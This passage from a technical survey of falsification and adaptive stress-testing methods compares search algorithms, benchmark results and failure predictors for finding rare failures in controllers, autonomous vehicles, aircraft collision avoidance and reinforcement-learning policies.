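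This kind of blocking is harmless in many robot tests. If the only requirement is that the robot must not fall, and each node holds the complete state, then two branches that reach the same state have the same possible futures, so exploring one of them is enough. Blocking becomes a problem when the distance leaves out something important. For example, two rollouts may have the gripper in the same place while the object is secure in one and slipping in the other. If the distance covers only the gripper's position, the search may neglect the second rollout because the first already covered that position.

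### Output Space Exploration

Ernst and Fejlek's remedy, Output Space Exploration, searches over whole trajectories instead of single states. It keeps a library of complete runs and repeats four steps:

1. Draw one, two or three target points, each consisting of a time and an output value. The probabilities are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7.
2. Find the stored run that passes closest to all of the points together.
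3. Change that run's input. Each segment has a 50% chance of receiving a random change, usually moderate but occasionally very large.
4. Simulate the changed input from start to finish and add the run to the library.

The distance in the second step is the sum of the squared differences between the run and each target point. Before squaring, each difference is divided by the range of outputs seen at that time.

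Suppose the targets are $y=7$ at 8 seconds and $y=-7$ at 25 seconds. The outputs seen so far span 16 units at 8 seconds and 30 units at 25 seconds, and the library holds three runs.

| Run | Output at 8 s | Output at 25 s | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: rises and stays high | 7 | 5 | 0.16 |
| B: falls and stays low | −7 | −7 | 0.77 |
| C: rises, then falls | 5 | −3 | 0.03 |

The method picks run C, although run A matches the first target perfectly and run B matches the second perfectly. C has the right shape, and changing its input may push it past both thresholds. If the method had used only the second target, it would have picked B, which is the mistake an RRT makes on this problem.

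Ernst and Fejlek found that single-point targets never led to a violation of the requirement, while two- and three-point targets did. They kept the single-point targets because these drove outputs to extreme values more reliably. Also to reach extreme values, the method draws targets from a band that extends 20% beyond the observed range on each side.

The method needs neither resets nor a robustness score, and the tester can check one library of runs against many requirements. However, the tester must choose which outputs to explore. For the car with an automatic transmission, exploring the car's speed worked well, but exploring only the engine speed or only the gear was little better than changing earlier inputs at random. Performance fell when the targets involved five or more numbers in total, so a robot with dozens of joints and contacts would need a good summary of its behavior in only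 a few numbers.

### Adaptive stress testing

Both kinds of exploration can turn up failures that hardly matter. A tester who controls another car can almost always cause a collision by swerving at the last moment. *Adaptive Stress Testing* therefore uses a probability model of the disturbances and looks for the most likely sequence that ends in a failure:

$$\max_{x_0,\dots,x_{T-1}}\ \prod_{t=0}^{T-1}p(x_t\mid s_t)\qquad\text{subject to } s_T\in E,$$

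where $E$ is the set of failure states. The framework treats this as a sequential decision problem. At each step, an adversary picks a disturbance $x_t$ and receives a reward:

- $\log p(x_t\mid s_t)$ at every step before the end;
- a bonus $R_E$ if the run ends in a failure;
- $-d$ if it ends without one, where $d$ is the miss distance, such as the smallest gap between two vehicles.

Adding log-probabilities is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so once the adversary can cause a failure, it gets a higher reward for causing a more likely one. Suppose the pushes on a robot follow a normal distribution, and either one push of 4 standard deviations or four pushes of 1.5 will knock it over. The single push has a log-density 8 below that of no push, while the four smaller pushes together are 4.5 below. The four pushes are about 33 times more likely under the model, so the adversary should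 learn to use them.

The result depends on this model. If real pushes come in bursts but are modelled as independent, the "most likely" failure may not be the one engineers should worry about. The reward also needs a useful miss distance. Without one, every run that avoids failure gets the same large penalty, which gives the adversary as little guidance as a flat score gives an optimiser.

### Tree search over random seeds

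Standard reinforcement learning can train the adversary if it can observe the state. For simulators with a hidden state, the framework uses a form of Monte Carlo tree search that controls only the random seed at each step. A node is the list of seeds that leads to it, and the search returns there by replaying the list. Each iteration has four stages:

1. Start from the beginning and follow the tree. At each node, either try a new random seed or reuse an earlier one. Reuse favors seeds with high average rewards, plus a bonus for those tried less often.
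2. On leaving the known part of the tree, add one new node.
3. Continue with random seeds until the run ends.
4. Use the total reward to update the averages along the path.

A rule limits how many seeds the search can try at each node. Without it, the search would never repeat a seed and so would not learn the seed's value. With the settings in the aviation study, the limit is about 25 seeds for a node with 100 visits.

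This search doesn't need a distance measure between states. It also makes fuller use of each replay than an RRT does, because every iteration runs to the end. But seeds have no meaningful order, so finding one that produces a dangerous gust doesn't help predict what the next seed will produce. The search can therefore reuse good beginnings but cannot make a gust slightly stronger.

### A study of aircraft collision avoidance

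The framework's main test was on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The testers had only a compiled program and could not see its internal state. They simulated encounters of up to 50 one-second steps and let the search control the random part of the pilots' flying. The simulated pilots obeyed every instruction, responding five seconds after the first and three seconds after each later one. A failure was a near mid-air collision, with the aircraft inside both the 500-foot and 100-foot limits described earlier.

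With 2,000 iterations per encounter, the search found a failure in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters. With three aircraft and 1,000 iterations, it found a failure in 25 of 100. In a separate comparison on two-aircraft encounters, with equal computing time for both methods, ordinary random simulation found no failures at any of the time limits tried.

As with any adaptive search, these percentages do not estimate the actual risk. Many of the scenarios were also very unlikely, such as a pilot first maneuvering sharply against the instruction and then obeying it. More informative scenarios included some three-aircraft encounters in which each aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two, and all three ended up flying at the same climb rate without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it.

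An extension of the framework runs two systems with the same seeds and rewards failures of one that the other avoids. In 2,700 encounters, it found near-collisions unique to ACAS X from 10 starting situations and near-collisions unique to the older system from 22. Engineers could use the same method to find where a retrained policy has become worse than its predecessor.

### Tree search or a trained adversary

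*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) compared tree search with an adversary trained by deep reinforcement learning. A simulated car with a hand-written driving model approached a crosswalk. The adversary controlled the pedestrians' acceleration and the noise in the car's measurements of them.

They report that reinforcement learning needed less than 1% as many simulator steps as tree search. Their results support this in two of three scenarios, but in the third it needed 43% as many. The totals for tree search are also the average number of steps to a first collision multiplied by 100, to represent repeated runs. Without that multiplication, reinforcement learning still needed fewer steps in the two scenarios that support the claim, but about 43 times as many in the third.

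| Scenario | Tree search, average per run | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian near the lane | 4.9 million | 0.8 million |
| One pedestrian farther back | 18,500 | 0.8 million |
| Two pedestrians | 16.1 million | 1 million |

Tree search needed much less computation than reinforcement learning to find a single collision in the easy scenario, where the pedestrian only had to keep walking. Reinforcement learning needed less in the two harder ones. It also found more probable collisions in all three scenarios, partly because tree search draws all its disturbances through random seeds and so could not set unnecessary sensor noise to zero.

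Only the easy scenario exposed a fault in the car, which ignored pedestrians until they had stepped onto the road. In the other two scenarios, the pedestrians were to blame. A likely failure may still be useless for repairing a policy if the definition of failure includes collisions that the policy didn't cause.

The likelihood can be hard to define. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (Du and Driggs-Campbell, 2023) tested a learned highway-driving policy by choosing one of five maneuvers for each of the eight nearest cars. This gives 390,625 combinations per step, with no obvious probability for each. The paper replaced the likelihood with a classifier trained on people's judgments of which states looked dangerous. In one of two setups, failing runs broke a formal safe-driving rule for a median of 32% of the run, compared with 21% under a reward based on the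 distance to the car ahead. The failures therefore involved more dangerous driving, but the search no longer favored the most likely ones.

### Reusing failures from a cheap simulator

Even the cheaper searches at the crosswalk took many thousands of steps, which is too many for a simulator that renders realistic camera images. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, first look for a failure in a cheap simulator and then adapt it to the expensive one. They use the backward algorithm, which trains an adversary from a single example by starting near the end:

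1. Find a failure in the cheap simulator.
2. Replay its disturbances in the expensive simulator and record the states along the way. The replay itself need not end in a failure.
3. Start the adversary 10 steps before the end and train it until it causes a failure.
4. Move the starting point back 4 steps and train again, keeping what the adversary has learned.
5. Repeat until the run starts from the beginning. If five moves in a row produce no failure, discard the example as an error of the cheap simulator.

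Each stage is easy because the adversary has already learned to finish the run. The early stages also use very short rollouts, so the method can often reject a false failure with little computation.

Koren and colleagues tested this on a similar crosswalk, again with a hand-written driving model. They varied how the two simulators differed and counted the steps to a failure.

| What the cheap simulator simplifies | Cheap steps | Expensive steps, backward algorithm | Expensive steps, direct search |
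|---|---|---|---|
| Time steps of 0.5 s instead of 0.1 s | 25,600 | 19,760 | 44,800 |
| State rounded to one decimal place | 57,200 | 13,320 | 46,800 |
| No filtering of noisy measurements | 112,000 | 18,600 | 44,800 |
| No simulated lidar | 100,000 | 6,330 | 135,000 |

Whether this saves time depends on how much faster the fast simulator is. In the filtering case, 112,000 fast steps replaced 26,200 slow ones, which saves time only if a fast step takes less than 23% as long as a slow one. In the lidar case, the method would save time even if both took equally long. The study gives one count per method and no spread over repeated runs, so small differences between the cases mean little.

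Starting from the adversary trained in the simulator that needs less compute further reduced the number of steps in the more compute-intensive simulator, to 2,750 in the filtering case. But in other trials this method found no failure, although training from scratch did, perhaps because the adversary had already stopped exploring.

Koren and colleagues also ran the method on DriveSim, Nvidia's simulator for self-driving cars, where it found a failure after 4,060 steps, which took 10 hours. At that speed, a direct search of 135,000 steps would take two weeks.

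The method can miss failures that do not occur in the low-fidelity simulator. If a policy misreads reflections on a wet road, the error will not appear in a simulator without reflections. Koren and colleagues accept this bias when the aim is to find a likely failure, but warn that it could cause users to seriously underestimate the failure probability.

### Trees of whole environments

These methods apply disturbances during a run. For a robot that must handle many different environments, the tester may want to change the environment itself. *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues, 2024) adapts planners to this task. Each node of the search tree contains an environment, the robot's complete trajectory through it and all its sensor readings. Each edge is a change to the environment.

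They tested a simulated car on a winding track with three obstacles. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning steered it using lidar images. The main version of the search works as follows:

1. In 80% of passes, pick the environment in which the car came closest to hitting an obstacle or leaving the track. In the other 20%, draw a random environment and pick the node most similar to it.
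2. Move a random selection of the obstacles.
3. Find the first moment at which the car's sensors would have registered the change.
4. Keep the run up to that moment and simulate the rest again.
5. Stop if the car fails. Otherwise add the new environment and run to the tree.

If an obstacle near the end of the track moves, the car drives the first part exactly as before, so the search doesn't have to simulate that part again. As with replay, this requires the simulation to be repeatable.

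Because each node holds a whole run, the method can also test requirements such as "the car must eventually reach the end of the track". A tree of partial runs is poorly suited to these requirements, since a car that has not yet arrived may still do so. The method also keeps two runs distinct when they pass through the same place, as Output Space Exploration does.

Elimelech and colleagues ran each method 20 times and averaged the effort needed to find a failure.

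| Method | Environments tested | Calls to the neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 182 | 11,564 |
| Genetic algorithm | 194 | 10,030 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 123 | 7,901 |
| Tree without guidance | 135 | 7,192 |
| Tree that always extends the closest call | 116 | 5,503 |
| RRT with full distance measure | 89 | 4,524 |

The RRT needed 61% fewer calls than uniform sampling. Most of the reduction came from testing fewer environments, because reusing the beginnings of runs only reduced the calls per environment from about 64 to 51.

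The number of uniform draws before a first failure has a standard deviation about equal to its mean, so the average of 182 over 20 runs has a standard error of about 41. The RRT's advantage is probably real, but the unguided tree may have tested fewer environments by luck. The car failed in roughly one of every 182 random environments, so uniform sampling can find a failure without much trouble.

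## Head-to-head benchmarks of random, multi-resolution and tree search

The winding-track experiment involved one car and one learned controller. Ernst and Fejlek ran a broader comparison on conventional control systems. Uniform sampling, multi-resolution sampling, an RRT and Output Space Exploration searched the same three simulated systems for violations of 74 requirements.

### The experiment

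The simplest system, the integrator, had 16 requirements. One was that the output must stay below 25 for 30 seconds. The car with an automatic transmission had 40 requirements on its speed, engine speed and gear. In the third system, five cars followed one another. The tester controlled the throttle and brake of the first car, a fixed rule drove the other four, and 18 requirements limited the gaps between the cars.

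Each method ran ten times on each system, with up to 20,000 simulations per run on the integrator and 10,000 on the other two. Every simulation counted toward all of that system's requirements. The RRT got twice as many simulations because its simulations are about half as long on average: each replays an earlier input and stops after one new segment.

Ernst and Fejlek also ran two simplified versions of Output Space Exploration that change earlier inputs in the same way but ignore the outputs. One always changes the latest input, and the other changes a randomly chosen earlier input. In the table, a success is a run that found at least one violation of a given requirement.

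| Method | Integrator (of 160) | Transmission (of 400) | Chasing cars (of 180) | Total (of 740) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output Space Exploration | 143 | 385 | 175 | 703 |
| Multi-resolution sampling | 147 | 359 | 179 | 685 |
| Changing the latest input | 71 | 343 | 116 | 530 |
| Changing a random earlier input | 56 | 323 | 117 | 496 |
| Uniform sampling | 34 | 237 | 36 | 307 |
| RRT | 44 | 190 | 8 | 242 |

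Blindly changing old inputs worked much better than drawing new ones uniformly. Choosing which run to change by aiming at unexplored outputs added at least 173 more successes.

### Tiny regions in easy places

Uniform sampling found no violations of 36 of the 74 requirements. Its ten runs on each system add up to at least 100,000 simulations, so with 95% confidence, at most about 3 in 100,000 uniformly sampled inputs violate any given one of these requirements. Multi-resolution sampling found violations of 35 of the 36 in at least one run, and of 31 in every run.

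It could do this because many violations need only simple or extreme inputs. To push the integrator's output above 25 in 30 seconds, the input must average more than 0.83 on a scale from −1 to 1. If a tester draws a new value uniformly every second, the chance of this is about 3 in $10^{21}$. But holding the input at 1 raises the output to 30. Although the failure region is tiny, it lies in a corner of the input space, which Ernst and Fejlek's multi-resolution sampling, based on FalStar, samples first.

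Multi-resolution sampling did worse when a violation needed precise timing or intermediate values. One requirement was that engine speed must not drop from 4,770 to 1,000 revolutions per minute within a second. Multi-resolution sampling never found a violation of it, while Output Space Exploration found one in six of ten runs. Multi-resolution sampling succeeded in only three runs on an integrator requirement that is violated only if the signal stays near zero for ten seconds, swings beyond 5, and returns to near zero for the last ten.

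Eight of the transmission requirements forbid a particular three-stage sequence, such as third gear, then second, then third again, each held for five seconds. Output Space Exploration succeeded in 76 of 80 runs on these, compared with 49 for multi-resolution sampling. On the other 32 transmission requirements, Output Space Exploration succeeded in 309 of 320 runs and multi-resolution sampling in 310, so Output Space Exploration's lead on this system comes entirely from the sequence requirements.

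Uniform sampling sometimes beat both kinds of output-guided search. Under one requirement, if the engine speed stays below 2,700, the car must not reach a speed of 50 in the first ten seconds. Uniform sampling found a violation in all ten runs, Output Space Exploration in three and the RRT in none. The violation needs fairly gentle acceleration, which a search that favors extreme speeds may rarely try.

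Ernst and Fejlek suggest combining the two best methods. Multi-resolution sampling often found its violations with a small fraction of the simulations, so it could run first, followed by Output Space Exploration on the remaining requirements.

### Why the tree did worst

The RRT did well on one kind of problem, requirements that limit how far the output may go. It violated four such requirements for the integrator in every run, while uniform sampling never violated any of them. As in motion planning, the tree grows outward, so it can build up an extreme output gradually instead of having to draw a whole input that happens to produce one.

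On the other 12 integrator requirements, the RRT succeeded in only 4 of 120 runs. Several of these require the output to go one way and then come back, and a tree can block itself on such a path. On the other two systems, the RRT did worse than uniform sampling even with twice as many simulations.

Another experiment by Ernst and Fejlek, which ran Output Space Exploration with single-point targets only, helps separate the causes. This version chooses a run to change in much the same way that an RRT chooses a node, but it changes the whole input instead of adding one segment. When both methods explored all the outputs of each system, this version succeeded 128, 381 and 152 times on the three systems, and the RRT succeeded 44, 190 and 8 times. Aiming at unexplored outputs therefore works well, and most of the RRT's disadvantage comes from building runs out of short random segments. The winding-track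 results support this, since the RRT that did best there stored a complete run in every node.

The comparison also assumes that the simulator cannot be reset to a saved state, so the RRT had to replay the beginning of each run. For the car, it made only 20,000 five-second extensions in the simulated time of 10,000 30-second runs. With reset, it could have made 60,000. Ernst and Fejlek expect that many more simulations, or larger changes at each step, would improve the RRT's results.

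### Optimisers on the same requirements

Ernst and Fejlek then tested CMA-ES, hill climbing and differential evolution on one requirement at a time. Hill climbing changes the current input at random and keeps the change unless the robustness score gets worse. Differential evolution recombines a population of inputs.

Hill climbing, CMA-ES and differential evolution each succeeded in at least 157 of 160 runs on the integrator. On the transmission, they succeeded in 382, 367 and 345 runs, respectively. The chasing cars were harder, with 129, 98 and 108 successes out of 180 in the same order.

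These totals are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. An optimiser could run up to 2,500 simulations for each requirement and started afresh on the next. The exploration methods ran 10,000 simulations for all 40 transmission requirements together, or 250 per requirement. But each of those simulations was checked against every requirement, so the exploration methods had four times as many chances as an optimiser to violate any particular one.

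Hill climbing needed an average of 2,894 simulations to violate all 16 integrator requirements, compared with the 20,000 allowed for exploration. On the chasing cars, it used 15,634 and succeeded less often than multi-resolution sampling did with 10,000. An optimiser is probably the better choice for testing one requirement with a good score, while exploration makes more sense with many requirements or poor scores.

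One chasing-cars requirement shows how badly a score can guide search. The gap between the third and fourth cars must exceed 12 at some point in every 30-second window. Uniform sampling found a violation in all ten of its runs, but the optimisers found none in their 30 runs combined. The optimisers had only a quarter as many simulations per run, but with useful scores, at least one of their runs should still have found a violation.

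### The ARCH-COMP competitions

Researchers who develop falsification tools compare them each year in a friendly competition called ARCH-COMP. The latest results, from July 2026, are in Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues (2026), *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*, and the previous results are in Khandait, Lyu and colleagues (2025), *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report*. Each team runs its tool ten times per requirement, normally with at most 1,500 simulations per run, and submits the inputs it found. The organisers then check as many of these inputs as their software can handle.

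Teams may choose the form of the input signals or use a fixed format, such as a throttle that can change only every five seconds. The reports include uniform random sampling as a baseline, and its results are the same in both years.

| Uniform random sampling | Free format | Fixed format |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements tested | 18 | 22 |
| Violated in all ten runs | 12 | 15 |
| Violated in some runs | 4 | 3 |
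| Never violated | 2 | 4 |

Most of these failures are not rare. Of the 15 requirements that uniform sampling always violated in the fixed format, the hardest took 472 simulations on average, which corresponds to a failure region of about 0.2% of the input space. For the four it never violated, 15,000 simulations without a failure imply, with 95% confidence, that the failure region is less than 0.02% of the input space.

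Good adaptive tools had a clear advantage on the harder requirements. CRLFal, new in 2026, trains an adversary by reinforcement learning and rewards it at each step for behavior that contributes to a violation. With at most 100 simulations per run, it violated 15 of 16 transmission and chasing-cars requirements in all ten runs, and the other in eight. Uniform sampling never violated two of the 16, even with 1,500 simulations. Another new tool, GLLMPro, uses OpenAI's GPT-5 to propose inputs. Its first simulation in every run broke the car's speed limit of 120, a requirement that uniform sampling never violated. This is another failure region that is tiny but easy to locate, since the car exceeds the limit at full throttle.

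Other tools sometimes did worse than uniform sampling. One requirement is that a car whose engine speed stays below 3,000 must not reach a speed of 50 within eight seconds. In the fixed format, uniform sampling found a violation in all ten runs. ARIsTEO, which fits a simple model to the system and searches that model for failures, succeeded in only four runs in 2026. Neither report names a winner.

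### Neural controllers in the competition

Four of the 30 requirements in 2026 concern neural-network controllers. Three are for the magnet described earlier, and the fourth is for a steam condenser controlled by a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier inputs. Another five use synthetic models, in which a trained network produces the outputs of the entire system.

For the magnet, uniform sampling in the fixed format found violations of the basic settling requirement in every run, and of the requirement on the first three seconds of motion in eight of ten. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues list zero violations of the second requirement for uniform sampling in the free format, but Khandait and colleagues explain in the 2025 report that nobody ran that test. The same is true of the F-16, the steam condenser and a looser version of the settling requirement that allows a larger error,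 so these zeros are missing results.

Whether a controller looks safe can depend on which tools take part in the benchmark, as the steam condenser results show. In 2025, a tool called FReaK found a violation of the condenser's pressure requirement in all ten runs, after 45 simulations on average. FReaK fits a linear model to the system and computes the input that comes closest to a violation. It did not take part in 2026, and none of the tools that tried the condenser that year found a violation.

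### Limits of the benchmarks

Benchmark designers largely decide how rare failures are. In ARCH-COMP, the gap between the last two chasing cars must not exceed 40, and uniform sampling finds a violation after 16 simulations on average in the fixed format. Ernst and Fejlek set the limit at 120, and uniform sampling found no violations in 100,000 simulations. A ranking of methods on one version may not apply to the other.

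The 74 requirements cover only three systems, so they are not 74 independent problems. A method that happens to suit the transmission gains on up to 40 requirements at once. Some methods were also tuned to the benchmarks. Ernst and Fejlek chose which outputs to explore after trying several options on the same benchmarks. In the competition, the ATheNA team examined each model and wrote a separate search goal for each requirement, such as bringing the average throttle close to 45%. An engineer testing a single product might reasonably do the same, but the results then depend on the engineer's understanding as well as the algorithm.

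The average number of simulations in the reports can also mislead because it includes only successful runs. On one synthetic model, a tool has an average of 8 simulations but succeeded in only one of ten runs.

Most of the systems have conventional controllers, a few input signals and repeatable behavior. Holding an input at its limit is a natural way to make such systems exceed a speed or a distance. A manipulation policy that reads camera images may instead fail at an ordinary combination of lighting, object position and friction, far from any corner of the search space. Multi-resolution sampling would then lose much of the advantage it had here, but these benchmarks do not measure how much.

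Finally, the true size of the failure region is usually unknown, so nobody can check whether a method's performance depends on it as theory predicts. Part-X is the only tool in either report that estimates this size, and some of its intervals can't be right. One transmission requirement is that the car stay in second gear for at least 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. In the fixed format, Part-X found violations in all ten runs, but both ends of its 95% interval for the failing volume were zero. Uniform sampling needed 74 simulations on average to find one, which suggests a volume of about 1.3%.

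When no tool finds a violation, we can't be sure that a failure region exists. In both years, no tool run on one synthetic model found a violation. The model's failures may be extremely rare, or it may have none.

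## Experiments on learned locomotion and driving policies

Most of the benchmark systems have conventional controllers, and their true failure rates are unknown. Researchers who test policies trained by reinforcement learning have more often measured the failure rate first, by running the policy from many thousands of random starts. Knowing this rate lets us measure how much a search method improves on random sampling when failures are that rare.

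In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) ran an early experiment of this kind on two simulated tasks. In one, a humanoid had to stay standing from a given starting pose, and it failed if its head dropped below 0.7 m. In the other, a car had to follow a track without hitting a wall, and the scenario was the track's shape, described by 12 numbers. They tested five policies for each task. The median humanoid policy, trained for nearly 300,000 rollouts, fell once in 110,000 rollouts, and the median driving policy crashed once in 1,000.

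A tester sampling at random would need about 330,000 rollouts to have a 95% chance of seeing a fall, more rollouts than training took. A tester who stopped earlier could easily conclude that the policy never falls.

### A failure predictor trained on weaker policies

A neural network could learn to predict where the policy fails, but it would need many failures as examples, and each one costs 110,000 random rollouts. Uesato and colleagues took their examples from the training process instead, when earlier versions of the policy failed far more often. Their method works as follows:

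1. During training, record the starting scenario of each rollout, whether the policy failed, how far training had progressed and how much random noise the training process added to the actions.
2. Discard the earliest rollouts, when the policy fails almost everywhere. Uesato and colleagues kept the last 200,000 for the humanoid and the last 150,000 for the car.
3. Train a network to predict the probability of failure from the other recorded information.
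4. Draw 10,000 new scenarios at random (1,000 for the car) and let the network score each one for the final policy.
5. Run the policy on the scenario with the highest score. If it succeeds, return to step 4.

The fourth step adds little time because scoring a scenario is much faster than simulating it. Drawing new scenarios each time reduces the risk of repeatedly running one that the predictor wrongly rates as likely to cause a failure. If the predictor were perfect, the best strategy would be to find the single scenario with the highest failure rate and run it until the policy failed.

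### What it cost to find one failure

Uesato and colleagues compared the predictor with random sampling and with a replay method, which reruns every scenario that caused a failure during training. The table shows the median expected number of rollouts before the first failure across five policies, with the range in brackets.

| Task | Random sampling | Replay | Predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) | 10,000 (9,000–220,000) | 33 (19–56) |
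| Driving | 1,000 (200–2,700) | no usable failures | 5 (3–11) |

The median reduction was 3,100-fold for the humanoid and 198-fold for driving. These figures exclude the time to train the predictor. With that time included, finding a fall took 76 minutes instead of 77 hours (61 times faster), and finding a crash took about 6 minutes instead of 2.7 hours (27 times faster). Collecting the training data took no extra time because the policy had to be trained anyway.

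If each starting pose either always or never leads to a fall, a batch of 10,000 random poses contains a failing one only about 9% of the time. By this rough calculation, even a perfect predictor would need 11 or 12 rollouts on average, compared with 33 for the actual predictor. The actual predictor needed 11 rollouts with batches of 100,000 poses and 173 with batches of 1,000.

### Why they did not use cross-entropy search

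The cross-entropy method is a standard way to search for rare events. It runs a set of tests, keeps those with the worst scores, moves the sampling distribution toward them and repeats, much as CMA-ES does. Uesato and colleagues argued that the cross-entropy method would not work on their problem because their only signal was pass or fail. Until the first failure, every test has the same score, as in the single-cell problem. The method would also need many failures to fit a useful distribution, which for the humanoid would take far more than 300,000 rollouts.

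They did not test this, and the argument applies only if the signal is pass or fail. The lowest height of the humanoid's head during a rollout would be a natural graded score, which a search could try to reduce. The experiment therefore shows that the predictor beats random sampling and replay, but not that it beats a search with a good score.

### Estimating the failure probability

Uesato and colleagues also used the predictor to estimate the failure probability $p$. They drew scenarios from the original distribution and ran each one with probability $\sqrt{f(\theta)}$, where $f(\theta)$ is the predicted failure rate in scenario $\theta$. To correct for the extra tests in dangerous scenarios, they gave each failure a smaller weight where tests were more frequent:

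$$\hat p=\frac{Z}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{y_t}{\sqrt{f(\theta_t)}} .$$

Here $T$ is the number of rollouts, $y_t$ is 1 if rollout $t$ failed and 0 otherwise, and $Z$ is the average of $\sqrt{f}$ over the original distribution. The method is a form of importance sampling. If the predicted failure rates of two scenarios are 4% and 0.01%, the method accepts the first 20% of the time and the second 1% of the time. The first is therefore 20 times as likely to be accepted, although its predicted failure rate is 400 times as high. The square root gives the most precise estimate when outcomes are noisy and the predictions are exact. If the predictions are wrong but never zero, the estimate is still correct on average, though it may be much less precise.

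For the humanoid, the method needed 15,000 rollouts to get within a factor of three of the true failure probability 95% of the time, compared with 510,000 for random sampling. For driving, it needed 750 rollouts, compared with 11,000. These 34-fold and 14-fold gains are much smaller than those for finding one failure, because an estimate has to account for every kind of failure.

The estimates also helped to choose between policies. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid policy from different points in training. By the end of the evaluation, random sampling had found no failures in 36 of them, so it could not rank those 36. The version chosen using the predictor failed less than a third as often as the one chosen by random sampling. Reliability went up and down during training, so the last version was not necessarily the safest.

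### Whether weak and strong policies fail in related places

The method assumes that earlier versions of a policy fail in some of the same situations as the final one. Uesato and colleagues illustrate this with an idealized case in which the failure rate of version $k$ in scenario $\theta$ is a product:

$$q_k(\theta)=g(\theta)\,h(k).$$

The first factor, $g$, describes how difficult the scenario is, and the second, $h$, describes how weak the policy is. If an earlier version fails 100 times as often as the final one, its rollouts provide 100 times as many failures for learning $g$. The predictor's estimate of $h$ for the final version can be badly wrong without affecting the search, because the error multiplies every score by the same number and leaves their order unchanged.

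The assumption that a policy's early failures resemble its later ones is wrong if training removes one weakness and leaves another. Suppose early versions of a humanoid policy fall when they start leaning forward, while the final version falls only when its feet start too close together. A search guided by a predictor trained mostly on the early falls would keep testing forward-leaning poses.

The accuracy of the probability estimates is evidence that the predictor did not give very low scores to an important group of failures. Such failures would have been rare in the tests but would have had very large weights, so the estimates would have varied widely. Uesato and colleagues checked the estimates against 5 million random driving rollouts and 20 million humanoid rollouts.

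Replaying scenarios that caused failures during training can miss the failures that remain in the final policy. One of the five humanoid policies had learned to handle every pose that caused a failure during training, but it kept the underlying weakness and still fell in other scenarios. For driving, the training tracks had sharper turns than the test tracks, so fewer than 20 of the failed training tracks could occur in the test, and none of them made the final policies crash. The predictor did better because it could generalize from old failures to similar scenarios that the policy had never encountered.

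In both tasks, the weak and strong policies came from the same training process. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether one policy's failures would help to test a policy with a different design, or one that engineers had already retrained on its known failures.

### Searching with the predictor instead of sampling

Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, also used a predictor trained on earlier failures, but used it to guide a search for new scenarios. Their tool, Indago, starts from a random scenario or one that caused a failure during training, and repeatedly changes it to raise the predicted failure probability. When the search time is over, it runs the policy on the resulting scenario. One version of the search calculates which parameter most affects the prediction and changes that one. For a parking policy,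 this might mean turning the car to face away from its parking space.

The experiments tested policies for parking a car, walking with a humanoid body and driving on a track. Each method proposed 100 scenarios per run, searching for 5 seconds per parking or walking scenario and 30 seconds per track, and every run was repeated ten times. Because the walking and driving simulators are noisy, each walking or driving scenario was run ten times and counted as a failure only if the policy failed more than half the time.

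Indago found 50% more failures overall than the sampling method of Uesato and colleagues. The failures it found were 78% more diverse in their scenarios and 74% more diverse in the resulting behavior. Its predictors were fairly poor, and only about a quarter of the failure predictions for parking and driving were correct on held-out data. Such predictors can still guide a search, which needs only a rough indication of which changes make a scenario harder.

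The policies had succeeded in all of their last 100 training rollouts, but their failure rate could still have been a few percent. The 50% gain therefore may not apply to a policy that fails once in 100,000 rollouts. When training had produced very few failures, Biagiola and Tonella replaced the predictor's pass-or-fail signal with a graded measure of how close the policy came to failing, such as how far the car strayed from the center of the track.

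*The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) adds a second goal to Indago, so that it searches for scenarios that differ from each other as well as ones likely to cause failure. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian et al., 2022) combines a learned predictor of faulty rollouts with a genetic algorithm, and finds significantly more faults in two policies than random testing does.

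### Testing harder tasks first

A tester without training data may still know which scenarios are hard. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026) uses this knowledge in a method called Prior Random Testing. The method spreads tests out, as adaptive random testing does, but starts with the values that the tester expects to be most difficult. For a robot that balances a pole, these are the largest initial tilts and speeds.

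The method builds each new test one parameter at a time:

1. For each parameter, find the value farthest from all values tested so far.
2. Choose the parameter where that distance is largest relative to its range, and set it close to that value.
3. Keep only the earlier tests that are similar in this parameter.
4. Repeat with the remaining parameters and the remaining tests.

Choosing values far from earlier tests favors the ends of each range. If a parameter runs from 0 to 1 and earlier tests used 0.3 and 0.8, the midpoint between them, 0.55, is 0.25 from the nearest test, while 0 is 0.3 away, so the method picks a value close to 0. If the hardest scenarios lie in the middle of a range, the tester can swap the middle and the ends before testing.

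Lin and colleagues measured the failure rate of four policies with 100,000 random tests each. They then ran each search method 20 times and recorded the average number of tests before the first failure.

| Method | Cart and pole | Lunar lander | Mountain car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 0.226% | 0.164% | 0.056% | 0.112% |
| Random testing | 492 | 533 | 2,177 | 1,261 |
| Prior Random Testing | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |
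| MDPFuzz | 2,341 | 616 | 96 | 1,268 |
| CureFuzz | 2,183 | 614 | 1,502 | 1,117 |
| Quality-diversity search | 1,617 | 567 | 656 | 1,789 |
| G-Model | 658 | 836 | over 96,000 | 4,008 |

Random testing needed 2.4 to 7.8 times as many tests as Prior Random Testing to find a failure. The smallest gain was for the humanoid, whose scenario has 47 parameters, and it may be overstated. At a failure rate of 0.112%, random testing should take 893 tests on average, so its 20 runs probably took more tests than expected by chance. Compared with the expected 893 tests, the gain is only 1.7-fold. On the humanoid, Prior Random Testing's differences from CureFuzz and the quality-diversity search were not statistically significant.

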